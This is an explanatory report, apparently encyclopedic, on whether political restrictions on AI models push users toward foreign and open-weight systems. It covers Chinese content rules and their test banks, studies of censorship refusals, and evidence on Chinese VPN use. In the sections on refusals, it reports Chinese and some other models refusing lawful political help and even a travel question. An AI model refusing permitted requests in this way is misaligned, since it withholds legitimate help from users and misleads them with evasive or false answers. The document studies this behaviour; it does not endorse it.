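# Do political restrictions on AI models push users toward foreign and open-weight systems?

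## Kinds of restriction and how one could make a user switch

Political restrictions on AI models are limits that governments impose, for political or security reasons, on what a model may say, who may use it, or whose models people may use. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading ones, and both governments now restrict them.

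Critics of political restrictions often argue that they backfire because a user who finds a model censored, withdrawn or forbidden will switch to another, perhaps one from a rival country or an open-weight model that no government can recall. But users also switch when a cheaper or better model comes out, which happens every few weeks regardless of government action. The main difficulty is telling which switches were caused by a restriction.

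The restrictions come in three kinds. A content rule is a state's requirement about what a model may or must say. China, for example, requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". An access cut-off withdraws a model from some or all of its users because of a government order, sanctions or the supplier's own rules about which countries it serves. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company disabled both for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A supplier ban forbids the use of models from a named company or country. US civilian agencies, for example, may no longer use products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Chen (2026) reported in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*.

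Governments can ban domestic suppliers as well as foreign ones. In February 2026, President Trump told every US agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

Users notice some of these limits far more readily than others. They notice when their access is cut off. A content rule can be easier to miss, because the model may avoid the question without admitting it instead of openly refusing. A user who mistakes such a deflection for an answer has no reason to switch.

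### Closed and open-weight models

How far a government can enforce a restriction depends on how the model reaches its users. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is available only through its owner's service or a licensed seller. Customers send text to a company's servers and receive an answer, and they can lose access within hours. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone may download, run and alter. DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, publish their weights. Once someone has downloaded a copy, neither the company nor a government can take it back, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* explains. The developer also can't see what people do with copies on their own hardware.

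Users need enough computing power to run an open-weight model, a condition Webster (2026) includes in his definition in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The largest open-weight models run on data-centre chips that few people own, so many users pay a hosting company to run them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted these hosts on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many competing models. Most closed models had a single seller, while fourteen open-weight models had at least ten, all offering the same weights at different prices. A government that wants to remove an open-weight model has to pursue the hosts one by one, some of them abroad, and still cannot reach the copies on private machines.

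### Where users can go, and which users

A user who wants to get away from a restriction has roughly four ways out.

The simplest way to switch is to open an account with a foreign service. This fails where the user's own government blocks the site or the foreign company declines to sell. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, for example, offers its models in China, including Hong Kong (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Downloading an open-weight model avoids both obstacles and lets the user keep using the model if its developer later withdraws it, but it requires suitable hardware and some skill.

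Users can also switch to a less restricted model from the same supplier, and this may be the most common move. The June order left every other Anthropic model available. Customers appear to treat one company's models as close substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one as use of the new model rose, while use of rival companies' models hardly changed.

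The last way around a restriction is to use a reseller, which sells access to a model that someone else made. A reseller may be a large cloud company or a trader who passes on access to a country where the maker does not sell. Someone who buys the restricted model through a reseller evades the restriction without changing models, so usage figures by model will not show the evasion. Governments try to close this route. For example, the American order against DeepSeek also covers third-party products built on its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

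Switching depends as much on the user as on the alternatives available. People who chat with a model mostly pay nothing or a flat subscription, so the price of a single answer hardly affects them. Habit, saved conversations and a familiar app keep them where they are. Evidence on this group is also the thinnest, because gateways don't record their use. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, warned that OpenRouter's data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT through its own app.

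Developers who build software on a model pay by the token, which is roughly a word or part of one, so every call adds to their bill. In June 2026, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Gordon. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines as very sensitive to cost, while firms with critical tasks keep paying high prices. Switching models through a gateway takes very little technical work, but it becomes harder once a team has tuned its prompts and tools to one provider, as Lisk (2026) points out in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*.

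Governments choose AI models for whole administrations and for years ahead, and they can react to a restriction that has not yet affected them. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon after the June order that companies and governments would reconsider building on any one model and would look at models from outside the United States. Several governments already wanted "sovereign AI" (models and infrastructure under domestic control). Fear of a future cut-off may influence governments more than any cut-off so far.

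### A simple model of the choice

Economists study choices like these by giving every option a score. For a given user, the value of model j is

V_j = quality_j − a × price_j − b × restriction_j − switching cost_j

Here a is how much the user minds paying and b is how much the user minds being restricted. The switching cost represents friction, meaning the time, money, skill or risk involved in getting around a restriction, and is zero for the model the user already has. If the user never notices a deflection, b × restriction is zero, however strict the rule behind it. An effective access cut-off is the opposite extreme, and the simplest way to handle it is to remove the model from the user's options.

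The score leaves out personal tastes that nobody has measured. To allow for them, add a random amount to each option's score, drawn separately for each user from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and let every user take the option with the highest total. The chance of choosing j then works out as

P(j) = exp(V_j) / [sum of exp(V_k) over all options k]

This is the logit model. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents weigh price against quality, traces the practice of estimating price sensitivity from such choices to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work.

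The following example uses invented numbers to show what the formula implies. Suppose all users start on model A, which has a quality of 6 and a price of 4, and that a = 0.25 and b = 1. Without any restriction, A scores 6 − 1 = 5. Model B is foreign and open-weight, with a price of 0.4, a tenth of A's price, and a switching cost of 2. Users can also stop using AI, which scores 0. If a government then imposes a restriction of size 2 on A, A's score falls to 3.

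B scores 5.1 − 0.1 − 2 = 3 if it is a near-equal with quality 5.1, and 2.1 − 0.1 − 2 = 0 if it is a much weaker model with quality 2.1.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Stay with A | Move to B | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B nearly as good, no restriction | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| B nearly as good, A restricted | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| B much weaker, no restriction | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| B much weaker, A restricted | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

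The same restriction raises B's share from about 12% to 49% in the first case and from under 1% to under 5% in the second. The odds between two options depend only on the gap between their scores, so lowering A's score by 2 divides its odds against any alternative by exp(2), about 7.4. A's odds against B fall from 7.4:1 to 1:1 in the first case, where B is nearly as good, and from 148:1 to 20:1 in the second, where B is much weaker and most users stay with A.

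### The displacement rate

The table also shows why counting departures is not enough. In the first case 48.8% of users ended up with B, but 11.8% would have gone there anyway. The displacement rate is the share of the users affected by a restriction who move to a foreign or open-weight model because of it:

displacement rate = share who move with the restriction − share who would have moved without it

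That gives 37% with a near-equal rival and about 4% with a weak one. People who give up or switch to another closed domestic model do not count.

Small changes to the example change the displacement rate considerably. Raising the switching cost from 2 to 4 cuts it from 37% to about 10%. If A is withdrawn completely while the near-equal B stays on sale, displacement reaches 83%. But if A's supplier also sells an older model of quality 5 at the same price, with a switching cost of only 0.5, then 61% of users take the older model after the cut-off and displacement is 27%. A cut-off that leaves a supplier's other models available should therefore help foreign rivals much less than one that removes them all.

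A known flaw of the plain logit is that it spreads the people who leave a model over the remaining options in proportion to those options' shares. A developer who leaves an expensive closed model is therefore treated as no likelier than anyone else to choose another closed one. Lisk tested this on OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026 with a nested logit, which sorts options into groups and lets users switch more readily within a group than between groups. The groups were open and closed models. When one product's price rose by 1%, use of another product in the same group rose by 0.126% on average, and use of a product in the other group rose by 0.008%, a ratio of about 15 (95% interval 10 to 49).

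If this result is right, most people who leave a closed model go to another closed model, and fewer move to open-weight models than market shares would suggest. The direction is more reliable than the exact ratio, because Lisk had to assume how much of the market lies outside OpenRouter, and the study's statistical model broke down when he assumed two-thirds. The study also concerns price changes. When one supplier raises its prices, users can avoid the increase by switching to another closed model. A government can restrict every closed model in its territory at once, and then switching to another closed model would not avoid the restriction.

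The mixed logit lets a and b differ from user to user, which suits a population that includes hobbyists, banks and ministries. But in the simulations in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), richer models of this family matched market shares more closely without predicting responses to price any more accurately. A model that fits current usage can therefore still be wrong about which systems users would switch to.

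The closest standard measure is the diversion ratio, which Fradkin describes as measuring how demand shifts when a product's price or availability changes. Measuring it properly would require an experiment that randomly gives some users access to a model and withholds it from others. Demirer and colleagues had no such experiment, so they compared usage before and after each model's launch. That comparison works only if nothing else disrupted the market at the same time and the event itself did not bring users onto the platform or drive them off it. A political restriction makes both conditions less likely to hold, because it makes headlines and rivals time their announcements to it.

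Gateways record tokens, and a developer who moves a job to a model at a tenth of the price may well run it ten times as often, so token shares can change sharply even when few people switch. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the world's model use, and nearly half of its recent traffic in Demirer and colleagues' data was programming. Switching can also be partial. Demirer and colleagues found that just under half of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud used more than one model in a month by mid-2025, but most of those put over 90% of their use on a single one.

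### Push, pull and friction

Three accounts compete to explain why users move, and they predict different things.

On the push account, the restriction itself drives users away. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) made a version of this argument, that penalising a domestic leader opens the market to cheaper foreign models. If this is right, use of foreign and open-weight models should depart from its earlier trend when the restriction takes effect. The change should be larger among the people the restriction covers than among everyone else, and some of it should reverse when the government relents. A fall in American companies' share over a long period is weak evidence for the push account. Asharq Al-Awsat reports, in a story about the June crackdown, that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between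 January and June 2026, but the order to Anthropic came on 12 June, when most of that period was over.

On the pull account, users follow price and quality and would have moved anyway. If so, usage should jump when a good model comes out or a price drops, and it should jump just as much among users whom no restriction affects. Some of the timing fits this account well. According to Quartz (2026), US companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from 8 February 2026, four months before the order, and those models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the top American ones. The Chinese state-run paper Global Times reported in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) that use of a new DeepSeek model rose by 302% in one week of August, though almost any popular product grows fast just after its launch.

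Price alone does not fully explain which models people use, however. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models in 2025 were almost 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured ability. Yet open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens that December, down from 45% in August. Either the closed models were better in ways the tests didn't measure, or something was keeping users from switching.

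The friction account starts from that second possibility and predicts that most people stay where they are. A motivated minority leaves, mainly people with the skill to switch easily, and many of them add a new model without dropping the old one. Figures in Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which draws on the spending records of American businesses, fit this pattern. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI used platforms serving many models, which Ramp treats as an imperfect proxy for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. Those firms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, against $10.59 for the median AI-spending business, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. This is compatible with the large token shares on OpenRouter, because a few heavy users can generate a great deal of traffic.

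The same equation includes all three accounts, with push in the restriction term, pull in quality and price, and friction in the switching cost. Their effects do not simply add up. In the invented example, improving B from weak to near-equal raises its share by about 11 percentage points when A is unrestricted. Restricting A while B is still weak raises it by 4. Doing both raises it by 48. The other 33 points come from the combination of the two changes, so there may be no single answer to how much was push and how much was pull. Comparing users inside and outside a restriction on the same date can still measure what the restriction added, given the rivals available then. The result would not apply to a year in which the rivals were better or worse.

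## How Chinese content rules change what models say

China regulates chatbots mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes them as the country's first regulation specific to generative AI and notes that China has no single comprehensive AI law. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

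No engineer can train a model on phrases that broad. Chinese authorities have therefore added a registration procedure and a detailed test.

### From the law to the test

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, according to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The rules do not apply to companies and laboratories that build or use a model without offering it to that public.

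A model offered only abroad therefore falls outside the Measures. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures as requiring approval of all Chinese-made models before release, which goes further than Article 2. The difference may matter little in practice, because a developer that sells both in China and abroad has little reason to train a second set of weights for foreign users. Those users may well get a model prepared for a Chinese test.

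Article 17 requires any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By 31 October 2026 the running total had reached 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on newly registered services. Another 955 apps that call a registered model instead of running their own had signed up with local offices. These apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so Chinese users can find out whose model it is.

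The regulator issued that notice in November 2026 under the same Interim Measures, so the basic framework is still in force. This year, five agencies also issued a rule on chatbots that imitate human companions. It was issued on 10 April and took effect on 15 July, according to the newsletter article *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A group of legal scholars in Nanjing has proposed a short general AI law.

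The test first appeared in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its text, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek among its drafters, so some of the companies subject to the test helped write it.

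Both versions list 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information. The company writes three banks of questions and tests its model on random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it covers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
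| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 risks on socialist values and discrimination | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", plus gender, age, occupation and health | At most 5% refused |

A model could reach the 90% mark while failing every question on the plainly political risks. There are three of these among the 31 risks: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each. If a company wrote only that minimum, a model that gave forbidden answers to all 150 and acceptable answers to the rest would score about 92.5%. The refusal bank is much harder to pass without refusing political questions. It needs 20 questions per risk, so at least 60 of the 500 would concern those three, and a model that answered all 60 would refuse no more than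 about 88%.

A company can't comply by having its model refuse every question about China, because the model would then fail the bank of questions it is required to answer. It has to discuss China's political system and history without saying anything forbidden. The easiest way to meet both requirements is probably to train the model to give approved answers, which users will find harder to recognise as a restriction than refusals.

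It is uncertain how strictly companies have to meet these marks. GB/T standards are recommended, not compulsory. The 2024 document put all the pass marks in its main text, while the 2025 standard keeps only the 90% mark there and moves the two refusal marks to an annex "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard, doubts that its stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. However, the regulator pays more attention to political content than to most of the other risks. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of compliance audits that focused on politically sensitive questions. The regulator can fine or close a service that breaks the rules.

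### Where a limit can sit

A company can restrict a model at three points: in the data it learns from, in the later training of its weights, and in the software that surrounds it when people use it.

The standard covers training data first. A company must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and drop the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks. TC260-003 also barred any information that China blocks online. The main text of the 2025 standard no longer contains that sentence, though it still requires companies to filter all training data. Such limits leave gaps in a model's knowledge. If its training data contains nothing about a protest, the model can't describe it and may give a wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing. Many of these gaps arise without any effort by the developer because,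 as Pan and Xu point out, decades of censorship have already removed most accounts of protests from the Chinese-language internet. State media that remains in the data can also bias answers.

After a model's initial training, developers show it examples of good and bad answers and adjust its weights until it tends to give answers like the good ones. American companies use the same methods to stop models from explaining how to build weapons. The Chinese standard recommends "safety fine-tuning" on examples labelled by human reviewers, and calls for labelling rules that cover all 31 risks. Because this training changes the weights, a downloaded copy of the model may keep its effects.

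A filter checks the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks what it catches without changing the model's weights. The standard's annex describes a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates every week. Yu reported in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* that in 2024, users had to restart the conversation when a filter caught a sensitive word. Pan and Xu saw Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic and then erase the conversation from the history. Under TC260-003, companies were to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, for instance by suspending their service. The 2025 standard lets companies choose the number but requires them to announce the rule. Models that run on a phone need a filter too, and the phone has to download updated keyword lists when it goes online.

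Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's filters or training, but the form of a refusal gives some indication of which one caused it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sorted refusals into three types. They attributed two of them, error messages and replies repeated word for word, to filters. The third, refusals in varied wording, more likely came from training, although in some cases the model simply didn't know the person it was asked about.

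### Refusals, wrong answers and short answers

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Most took the form "Please tell me about" a person, event or law. For most models, the researchers ran 100 separate conversations and asked every question once in each, in shuffled order.

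When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The researchers picked topics that China is known to censor, so these figures are a poor guide to how often Chinese models refuse political questions in general. The researchers also counted only short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals, so the figures leave out long evasive answers.

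Some of those evasive answers also appear in the accuracy results. Pan and Xu called a reply completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%, while the GPT models ranged from 6% to 10%. Pan and Xu left Llama out because translating its English replies could introduce errors. Some inaccurate replies disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A model could have made a few of these errors simply because it knew little about the subject, and the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than the American models.

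The evidence on length is weaker. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals, but the supplement to Pan and Xu shows that much of the difference comes from GPT-4o, which averaged nearly 1,000 characters. DeepSeek averaged around 400, about the same as GPT-4 and more than Llama 2. Comparing each model's answers across sets of questions is more informative. DeepSeek averaged about 590 characters on the less sensitive questions. Its answers were roughly a third shorter over the full set, while GPT-4o's were about a ninth shorter.

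The researchers then looked for explanations other than government rules. One is that Chinese models learn from censored Chinese text. If that fully explained the difference, language should matter most, with Chinese models refusing less in English and GPT-4 refusing more in Chinese. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese, but the change was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. All the models were tested in both languages, but only the Chinese developers had to satisfy the Chinese regulator. Training data could still play a part, because the same weights answer in both languages and a gap in what a model learned could affect either.

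A second possibility is that Chinese models are weaker or more cautious in general. Thirty of the questions tested this by covering subjects that people in China can discuss or that have a well-known official version, such as Xi Jinping, the Great Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these questions far less, and the gap with the American models mostly closed, which a general weakness would not explain.

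The timing also fits a regulatory cause, though only loosely. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Interim Measures. But it also came out of a university, and one model isn't enough to tell which factor explains its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

The study's age is a further limit. Its questions date from June 2023 and cover nothing later. The researchers tested seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025, and developers have since replaced all nine. The researchers also used the models' programming interfaces, and the ordinary apps may apply additional filters.

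### The same request in three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten newer models with a design that avoids comparing one company's product with another's. Four models were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four were American (among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) and two were small open-weight models. The researchers wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

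| Share of requests refused (asked in English) | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain a difference of about 62 percentage points between requests that differ only in place. The invented cities also rule out the explanation that naming any real location triggers a refusal.

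The American models showed the same pattern, but weaker, and the reason is unclear. They may have learned it from text about China, or from training that makes them careful when a user could get into trouble. A model's sensitivity to China does not by itself prove that Chinese regulation caused it. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause.

The experiment also varied whether requests expressed an opinion or sought to organise people, and whether they supported or opposed the government. Research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models behaved similarly. The Chinese ones refused 23.6% of requests to express support for the government and 41.7% of requests to criticise it, compared with 53.7% of requests to organise in its favour and 65.7% of requests to organise against it. On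 average, the refusal rate was about 27 points higher for organising than for expressing an opinion, and about 15 points higher for opposing the government than for supporting it.

The 42% refusal rate for plain criticism is still higher than the older research would predict. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled criticism as non-organising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify many of the requests to organise in China. One plausible reason for the extra refusals is that a developer risks punishment for an answer that goes too far but faces little penalty for an unnecessary refusal.

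The team repeated the experiment in Chinese and found that organising had nearly the same effect, 29 points. The gap between requests set in China and those set abroad persisted but was about 42 points smaller. Models also deflected more often, referring users to official channels or giving a heavily qualified reply instead of the requested help. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and only 2% in English. Counting them as refusals widened the China gap, but it remained smaller than in English. Two AI reviewers coded the Chinese replies, and the researchers treat that coding as preliminary, so the exact share of deflections could change.

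A broader comparison in the same paper gave a much less certain result. It tested whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful requests that were political, such as help with rigging an election. The estimated gap was 18.4 points in that direction, but with only eight models, a random split into two groups would produce one at least that large about 24% of the time (p = 0.243). The gap also vanished when the researchers removed GPT-4o and Gemini. This result does not contradict Pan and Xu, who asked for information rather than help with repression, but it shows how much a country's average depends on the models and questions chosen. The experiment with swapped city names is better evidence because it compares each model with itself. However, its 86% figure applies to requests for help with political activity in China, which few users ever make.

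### Russian models and the American order

Like Chinese models, the Russian models GigaChat, from Sberbank, and YandexGPT say less about politics at home. Noels and colleagues analysed more than 156,000 replies about 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. They found that both Russian models refused very often in Russian, and more often about people born in Russia than about anyone else. Many of these refusals repeated the same text, which suggests a filter. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that there was plenty of information on the internet and linked to a search page.

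DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but tended to leave out facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The evidence on omissions is thin because the models agreed on such facts for only nine of 57 Chinese-born figures. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. A company may therefore restrict discussion of domestic politics for commercial reasons or to avoid a scandal, even if no law requires it. The study tested models from 2024 and did not try to trace refusals to particular rules.

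The United States also has a content rule, but it is much narrower. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model should be truthful when users ask for facts, and it should be ideologically neutral, which the order defines partly as not favouring "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A company whose model fails the standard can lose a government contract, but it can still sell the model to everyone else.

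The Chinese rules, by contrast, determine whether a service can be offered to the mainland public at all. The American order could still affect private users indirectly if companies adjust a model to suit the government and sell that same model to everyone. Officials also have some room to press suppliers because the meaning of "neutral" is open to dispute. But Americans who dislike the result can choose another American model, so the order gives private users little reason to look abroad.

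### What a user with no political questions notices

Most people use a chatbot to write, code, translate or look things up, and they hardly notice the Chinese rules. Yu found in 2024 that leading Chinese models came close to ChatGPT on open questions that avoided sensitive subjects, especially in English. The test standard also limits the effect on ordinary use, since a model that refuses too many ordinary questions should fail it.

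Chinese models sometimes refuse requests that seem unrelated to politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing, and it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. Liu and colleagues included a dozen requests about non-political activities, and the Chinese models refused the ones that involved organising people more often than the others, by about eight percentage points. With so few requests, that difference amounts to a handful of replies. A business that builds a travel guide or a school tool on a Chinese model could run into such refusals without knowing the cause, and its customers might not know that the model was Chinese.

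Not all users who ask about politics notice the limits either. Pan and Xu suggest that well-informed people often ask about forbidden subjects to test the system and learn little from the answer. People who know less may ask because they want to know. Unlike a reader who already knows who Liu Xiaobo was, a student who has never heard the name will not realize that the Japanese scientist is invented, and so has no reason to try another model.

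## What users in China do about restricted models

Even people who know that a chatbot censors its answers may not look for another. The best evidence on this predates chatbots and comes from research on how people in China responded when they got free access to blocked websites, or when a site they were used to was suddenly blocked. Those findings apply to AI models only by analogy, but the evidence about AI models themselves is much weaker.

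### Students with free access to blocked sites

The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, keeps out Google, YouTube and news sites such as the BBC and *The New York Times*. People get around it with tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through a computer abroad. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019, tested whether students would read censored news if they could use such a tool for free.

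In November 2015, the two economists recruited 1,807 undergraduates in Beijing, most of them from one of the country's top universities. They set aside 331 students who already used a tool for bypassing censorship. About two-thirds of the rest, chosen at random, got a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The economists also encouraged some students to read foreign news during the first four months. The tool logged the foreign sites students visited. In April 2017, 1,372 of the recruits completed the final survey.

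Of the students who got the tool without encouragement, only 55% activated it. Missed messages can't explain much of the shortfall, because 86% of the students who won a video-streaming subscription, announced in the same way, activated it within a week. About 27% of those who activated the tool rarely used it. Of the other 73%, fewer than 5% visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. So at most about 2% of the students who got the tool without encouragement (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05) visited foreign news sites that often.

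The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of that on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang couldn't see what users searched for or watched there, so some may have come across political content. Fear of surveillance seems a poor explanation for the lack of interest in news, since most participants visited a pornographic site at least once over a connection they knew was logged.

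Chen and Yang first encouraged students with newsletters about foreign news sites, but these had little effect. They then ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool went from hardly reading the paper to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading it after the payments ended. Encouragement also raised activation by 14 percentage points. At the end, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their subscriptions. But about 21% of the students without encouragement also meant to renew, and almost none of them read foreign news, so people who pay to get past the firewall often want it for something other than foreign news.

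Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Low demand of this kind can change, though in this case it took money. A chatbot user who has only seen approved answers may likewise undervalue uncensored ones. However, elite students are better with technology than most people in China but also better informed to begin with, so Chen and Yang could not say whether the average citizen would respond more or less.

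### Friction, sudden blocks and crises

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, attributes the low use of VPNs to friction. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* summarises her argument that censorship works like a tax. People can still get forbidden information if they spend extra time and money, but most don't think it's worth the bother. Those who do are mostly 35 or under, with a degree, good English and an interest in international politics.

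Chen and Yang cite estimates that about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought tools to get around the firewall around 2010, and that about 5% of city residents got around it in 2015. The share may still be that low. Human Rights in China, a campaign group, reports that leaked traffic records point to VPN use by a few percent of people, far below the often-quoted 30% (HRIC, 2026). The records come from Xinjiang, the most heavily surveilled region in the country, so they are weak evidence about VPN use in Beijing or Shenzhen.

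Friction deters people less when a government blocks something they already use every day. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) tracked posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of daily users in their sample fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, so roughly 53% got around the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China.

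Many of the newcomers also joined Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, mostly to follow entertainers and athletes. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia jumped too. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people evade a block to keep up a habit and then find that the same tool gives them access to other blocked sites.

A crisis can also push people to get around censorship, even without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the number of people in China posting on Twitter in Chinese rose by 40% after the Wuhan lockdown of January 2020, then settled about 10% above its earlier level. Chinese-language Wikipedia also gained readers, including for pages on dissidents and historical events unrelated to the epidemic. Readers of the Italian,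 German, Persian and Russian editions, in countries that had early outbreaks but did not block Wikipedia, showed no such interest in unrelated politics. This makes it more likely that the Chinese readers were catching up on what censorship had kept from them.

These effects can be proportionally large but still involve few people. Chang and colleagues estimate the lasting gain at roughly 320,000 Twitter users, fewer than one in 2,000 Chinese internet users. This may also reconcile the Instagram study with the student experiment, because even a small share of several million new VPN users can visibly increase page views.

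Neither trigger normally applies to chatbots. Most Chinese chatbots had content limits when they were released to the public, so their users did not lose access to an uncensored version. OpenAI's withdrawal from China in 2024 was closer to a sudden block, but an American company imposed it.

Refusals can still become more noticeable at certain times of year. HRIC reports that around the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, Doubao, the chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, refused to explain the English phrase "It's my duty", which comes from a BBC clip of a student cycling to the square. Doubao instead returned an error message about a suspected violation of its terms. If Roberts is right, a refusal that visible during a real emergency would be the most likely thing to send users elsewhere.

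### Seven hundred million users

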